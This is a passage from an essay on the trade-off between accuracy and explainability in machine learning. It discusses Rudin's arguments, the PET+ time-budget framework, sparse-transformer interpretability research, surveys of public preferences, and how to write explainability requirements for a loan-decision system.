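The objection is stronger against the Rashomon argument, which depends on small models approximating large ones. Semenova and colleagues cite a result about models that divide the input space into N regions and make one prediction in each, as decision trees do. With d features, the guaranteed approximation error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). Halving that error takes four times as many regions with two features, but about a million times as many with 20. Real problems can be much easier than this worst case, as the seven-leaf tree for the FICO data shows. But for a photograph with thousands of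 pixels, the guarantee gives no reason to expect a small tree to approximate a large model well.

Rudin points out that a large model's decisions can still have short explanations. A bank could use hundreds of grounds for refusal, such as "at least 4 bad past trades", any one of which is enough. A rejected applicant would only have to see the one that applied to her, though an auditor would still have to read them all.

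Crook and colleagues' remaining objection is that a good simple model might exist but take unreasonably long to find. Finding the best decision tree, for example, is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. Rudin herself said in 2019 that such models "may be hard to find", and that checking every possible rule list might take until the end of the universe.

But NP-hardness concerns the worst case. CORELS uses theorems to rule out most rule lists without checking them, and it found the best one for the Florida data in under a minute. Another algorithm, GOSDT, found the seven-leaf credit tree in 8.1 seconds. A faster version of it takes candidate splits from boosted trees, so a black-box model can help find a simple model to replace it. In her 2025 paper, Rudin says that researchers can now find accurate sparse trees within seconds or minutes, even for large data sets.

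For tabular data, then, computing time is a much smaller obstacle than Crook and colleagues suggest, but it is still an obstacle. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets, reports significantly longer training times for methods that explicitly optimise for sparse models. It also finds no stable ranking of methods for classification, so a developer may have to try several. Developers also need time to prepare the data and build good features, which is part of the reason Crook and colleagues add development time to the trade-off.

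### Where the two sides now agree

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 data sets, tuning them extensively in 68,500 runs. They found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data. Unlike a plain linear model, an additive model can represent a risk that falls with age and then levels off.

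A current test of Rudin's position should also include tabular foundation models, networks trained on many tables and then applied to new ones. The FICO comparison includes none. Such models could also support her position. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses foundation models to choose which interactions an additive model should include. Rudin does not object to black boxes in this role, since she recommends using them to set a baseline that the interpretable model should match.

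In 2025, Rudin limited her claim to noisy problems, such as predicting reoffending or future illness. In a non-noisy problem, the input determines the answer. For example, if a photograph shows a chair, the correct label is always "chair". She counts vision and language as non-noisy, and concedes that neural networks dominate in both. She and her co-authors also allow exceptions to their preference for interpretable models, such as when nobody has a practical way to build one.

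Crook and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2023. They recommend considering a black box with post-hoc explanations where good performance depends on hidden patterns, and careful feature engineering where it does not. Both sides now think the choice depends on the domain, and they would probably agree on what to recommend for a table of loan applications or a photo classifier.

Crook and colleagues disagree with Rudin about which property of the domain matters. Rudin looks at noise, while they look at how complex and numerous the useful features are. A noisy domain can also have many complex features. Predicting the next word of a text is noisy by Rudin's definition, since "She ordered a" could continue with "coffee" or "taxi". Huge networks still do it best, presumably because the patterns are complex and there is a vast amount of text to learn them from. So noise alone does not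 make a simple model competitive. A problem without noise does not always need a complex model either. Rudin and colleagues note that almost any method can recognise the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard set of images.

The hardest cases combine noisy outcomes with raw images or video, such as the Norwegian team's prediction of cerebral palsy risk from videos of infants. The noise suggests that a simple model might be as accurate, but someone would first have to turn the pixels into meaningful features. Studies of tabular data cannot show whether that is possible, because their features are already meaningful.

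The two sides also still disagree about images. Rudin and her co-authors claim in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that many methods make image networks substantially more interpretable without reducing their accuracy, even on the hardest benchmarks. Her later concession about complex networks is consistent with this because a network that compares birds' heads is itself complex. Whether such a network refutes the trade-off for images depends on how much of a model people must be able to follow for it to count as explainable.

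## Adding time, domain and risk to the trade-off

A simple model that matches a black box's performance can take months to build. Crook and colleagues think Rudin allows this time for simple models but not for black boxes. Their revised claim, PET+, makes time part of the trade-off.

### Equal effort for both approaches

Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models can take considerable computation and domain knowledge, that many organisations lack analysts with the right training, and that a black box is much easier when the data are clean and complete. She thinks the effort is worthwhile for high-stakes decisions, because an analyst's time costs less than a flawed or overly complicated model.

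Crook and colleagues agree with Rudin about high stakes, but object that she never asks how well the same analysts could explain a black box given the same amount of time. Suppose a bank's team spends six months engineering features for a simple scoring model. The fair comparison is with a network that the team trains in a few weeks and studies for the remaining months, using methods that examine its internal structure, rather than with a network and a heat map produced in an afternoon. In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off*, a review on his blog about explainable AI, Hatwell finds this the strongest part of the paper, since deep learning spares a team the feature engineering and leaves more time for explanation.

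The principle is sound, but the same effort may not produce equally good results for both approaches. Rudin would answer that no amount of time makes a post-hoc explanation faithful. Explanations of single decisions can be faithful, but they take little time, so extra months would matter most for explaining a whole network. Crook and colleagues give no example of a team that has explained a whole high-stakes model this way. Time spent on a readable model can also improve the data, as it did in work on New York's manholes.

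### What PET+ adds

PET+ adds the condition "given the same temporal resources" to the original trade-off claim. With more time, developers may be able to improve performance or explainability without lowering the other. Crook and colleagues hold expertise and money fixed to keep the claim to three dimensions.

Each time budget therefore has its own Pareto frontier, and a longer budget can move the frontier outward. After two months, a team might have to choose between a crude rule list and an unexplained network. After six months, it might also have an additive model that is better than the rule list in both performance and explainability. PET+ leaves open whether the frontier ever shrinks to a single model, so Rudin could accept it and add that a few months are enough to make the trade-off negligible for most noisy tabular datasets. The word "may" also makes the second half of the claim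 very hard to refute, since a year of work without improvement would be consistent with it.

Time here means development time. *Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks* (2024) takes up PET+ but treats time as the time a computer needs to train a model, which it connects to training's carbon footprint. Training can take far less time than development. An algorithm found the seven-leaf tree for FICO's credit data in seconds, but preparing such data can take analysts months.

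Crook and colleagues add further factors to the trade-off between performance and explainability. Development resources (time, expertise and money) and the features of the domain, including any hidden patterns, limit how much of each a team can achieve. Moral risks, financial risks and risks to a firm's reputation determine how much the two matter relative to each other, but do not change what a team can achieve.

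### A frontier with data behind it

Crook and colleagues illustrate PET+ with a curved surface in three dimensions. The axes are performance and explainability, each from 0 to 100%, and time, from 0 to 5 with no unit. The surface is not based on data, so Rudin's criticism of the DARPA chart applies to it too. It can also be defended in the same way, because Crook and colleagues call their figure idealised.

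Two years later, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI measured a frontier of this kind in small language models (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They trained the models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections to trace. They measured capability by how well a model predicted the next piece of code. To measure interpretability, they used 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they removed every part of the model that the task did not need and counted the connections in the remaining circuit.

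At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. When the team enlarged the model but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, circuit size and predictions both improved. PET+ describes the same pattern, but with developers' time as the budget instead of model size and computing.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same capability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that developers still struggle to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

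Within those limits, the researchers came to understand parts of the models very well. One circuit determines how to close a nested list by averaging a signal over the preceding text. The team correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake, and such lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar capability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can even be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

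Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, in models designed to be readable, and each circuit took about a day of a researcher's work. In ordinary models that predicted code equally well, the circuits were about 16 times larger. So where an accurate simple model is available, a team with six months will probably get further by building it than by reverse-engineering a network.

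### Comparing plans by their cost over time

Crook and colleagues turn PET+ into an optimisation problem. At the start some system, possibly a person, makes a certain kind of decision, and in every period it produces a cost. The cost is inversely proportional to a weighted sum of performance P and explainability E. With the constant set to 1, and months as periods, this gives

cost per month = 1 / (wP × P + wE × E).

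A research team chooses a sequence of actions, such as developing, explaining and deploying models. Its regret is the total cost of that sequence minus the total cost of the best possible one. The team's skills limit which actions it can take, its knowledge limits how well it can predict their value, and the time available limits how many it can fit in. The domain determines how much each action actually improves performance and explainability, and the risks determine how much weight each of the two gets.

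In an invented example covering 12 months, a court gives performance a weight of 0.4 and explainability a weight of 0.6, while a hospital gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

| System | P | E | Monthly cost, court | Monthly cost, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present system | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.563 | 1.449 |
| Black box, poorly explained | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.852 | 1.190 |
| Black box, better explained | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.389 | 1.149 |
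| Engineered simple model | 0.86 | 0.90 | 1.131 | 1.157 |

Under Plan A, the team deploys the black box after month 2 and improves its explanations by the end of month 8. The court therefore pays for two months of the present system, six of the poorly explained black box and four of the better explained one:

2 × 1.563 + 6 × 1.852 + 4 × 1.389 = 19.8.

Under Plan B, the team keeps the present system for six months and then deploys the simple model, which gives the court a total loss of 6 × 1.563 + 6 × 1.131 = 16.2. For the hospital, the total loss is 14.6 under Plan A and 15.6 under Plan B. If these are the only two plans, the regret from choosing the wrong one is 3.6 for the court and 1.0 for the hospital. The two plans have the same loss when performance has about 75% of the weight.

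Timing explains most of this. By the end of the year, either model would serve the hospital almost equally well, but Plan A is better there because the black box arrives four months earlier. In the court, the black box does harm in those early months, and Plan A's total cost exceeds the 18.8 for keeping the present system all year. Comparing only the finished models would miss both effects.

### How people weigh accuracy against explanation

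The weights in the example follow a suggestion by Crook and colleagues that explainability may be particularly important in court and performance in medicine. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, put a similar question to two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry. The 36 jurors heard expert witnesses and deliberated for five days, then chose between a system that gave full explanations but was less accurate than human experts, one that gave partial explanations and was as accurate as experts, and one that gave no explanations but was more accurate than experts.

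| Scenario | Full explanation | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| Kidney transplants | 3% | 6% | 92% |
| Recruitment | 19% | 56% | 25% |
| Criminal justice | 42% | 36% | 22% |

Jurors thought a patient mainly needs to know that there is a matching kidney, and cares less about how the system found it. A rejected job applicant or an offender can use an explanation to do better next time. Jurors also worried more about biased data in recruitment and criminal justice. The choice of witnesses may have influenced the votes, because the medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, while the witnesses for the other two scenarios were users of the systems, such as recruiters.

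In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) found the same tendency in an online experiment. They asked 468 people to choose a system for an organisation. The systems were 75%, 85% or 95% accurate, and the more accurate ones were less transparent. The odds of choosing a more accurate system were about 1.9 times as high in medicine as in hiring or credit scoring, and 1.7 times as high as in criminal justice. But the area of use, together with the other conditions the researchers varied, explained only about 4% of the variation in people's choices, so knowing that a system is for a hospital is little help in predicting what a particular person will prefer.

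Other medical surveys found the opposite. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked 596 people in Singapore to choose between imaginary hospital systems that differed in six respects. Explainability accounted for 27.7% of the total importance in their choices, and the quality of the system's suggestions for about 9%. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a survey in which dermatology patients also ranked explainability above accuracy, by 26.6% to 20.6%.

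The results from Singapore and Britain conflict less than they appear to. Every system in the Singapore survey was at least as good as a doctor, so nobody had to accept worse care to get an explanation, whereas the British jurors had to give up accuracy. The importance people attach to explanation depends on how much they must give up for it, so a hospital cannot simply copy the weights it gives accuracy and explanation from a survey that offered different choices.

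The answer also depends on whom the hospital asks. Van der Veer and colleagues mention a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, but the survey did not ask them to give up accuracy for it. Van der Veer and colleagues also point out that physicians often have to answer for a decision and may want to be able to explain it.

### Problems with adding the two together

Even if everybody agreed on the weights, explainability would still have no agreed unit. Gao and colleagues count connections, while Herm and colleagues asked students for ratings from 1 to 7. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) scores an explanation by how few features it needs to preserve the model's performance. On data about loan defaults, most explanation methods scored around 0.55. This score can help a developer choose between explanation methods, but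 it doesn't show whether a judge would understand the explanation better than a three-rule list.

Without a unit, the weights have no fixed meaning, because tripling every explainability score has the same effect on the cost as tripling the explainability weight. In the hospital example, either change would be just enough to give Plan B the lower cost.

A single score also hides differences between people. In a later interview with Steffen, *Let's Talk AI with Timo Speith*, Speith says that a layperson needs a different explanation from a developer, a regulator or a hospital manager. A model could have a high E for its developers and a very low one for patients.

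The most serious problem for requirements is that a weighted sum lets performance compensate for any lack of explainability. With the hospital's weights, a black box with P at 0.90 and no explanation would score 0.81, well above the present system's 0.69. The law often forbids such an exchange. In the United States, a lender must give specific reasons when it refuses someone a loan, however accurate its model is. CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from a Brussels think tank on regulation, lists similar duties in EU law, including the duty under data protection law to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

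People who work with such systems also think in terms of minimum requirements. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) reports interviews with 20 finance professionals, from developers to regulators. They treated accuracy and legal compliance as conditions a system must meet before anything else counts, and cost and speed as practical limits. Whether people would adopt the system depended on how easy it was to understand.

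Setting a minimum for E can reverse the result of the optimisation. If the hospital may not deploy anything with an E below 0.60, Plan A has to wait until the end of month 8. This raises its cost to 16.2, so Plan B becomes the better choice at 15.6. Crook and colleagues don't include such limits in their framework, although a requirements engineer would normally start with them. They could easily add them by excluding every plan that breaks a limit and minimising the cost of the rest.

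### Writing the requirement

For practical use, Crook and colleagues offer four questions: what expertise and tools are available, what the budgets of time and money are, what the domain is like, and how important performance and explainability are relative to each other. Hatwell praises the paper's position but calls it "quite generic" about requirements engineering. He is right, since any manager of an AI project could ask these questions. Crook and colleagues don't explain how to turn the answers into something a developer can build and a client can check.

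A hypothetical American bank wants a new system for loan applications. Its analysts know credit data well but have never built a sparse model. Free software for this exists, so they need some training but not a new team. They have six months. The data are tables with meaningful columns, and the outcome is noisy. Simple models did as well as black boxes on similar data from FICO, so the bank should start with a simple model.

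The last question needs two answers. The duty to give reasons is a minimum, and the bank can weigh accuracy against further explainability only above it. The engineer should also ask applicants, loan officers and auditors separately what they need to know. The bank might then adopt these requirements:

- Every refused applicant receives the conditions that led to the refusal, in words she can check against her own file.
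- An auditor can recompute any decision by hand from the model's documentation.
- On recent applications that the team has kept out of training, accuracy is at most two percentage points below that of the best black box the team has tried.

Accuracy varied by roughly two points between test samples in the FICO comparison, so a smaller margin might let chance determine the choice of model. The third requirement also means the team must build both kinds of model. Similarly, Rudin proposes legally requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. Her stricter proposal would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well.

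*From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026), a study of how developers write explainability requirements, found that weak requirements often did not specify what the explanation should contain or how to tell whether the system meets them. The requirement "The model must be explainable" specifies neither.

Because time is part of the trade-off, the bank should also set a date to compare the candidate models, perhaps the end of month 4. If the simple model is still too inaccurate then, the bank can extend the project, relax the accuracy requirement, or switch to a black box. If it switches, it has to drop the auditor's requirement and test whether the reasons it gives applicants accurately describe how the model makes decisions.

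In the interview, Speith says that no single solution fits every case and that people may have to evaluate each system individually. He doubts that a general list of criteria for low and high stakes is feasible. The bank's requirement for auditors, for example, would not suit the Norwegian system that predicts cerebral palsy from videos.
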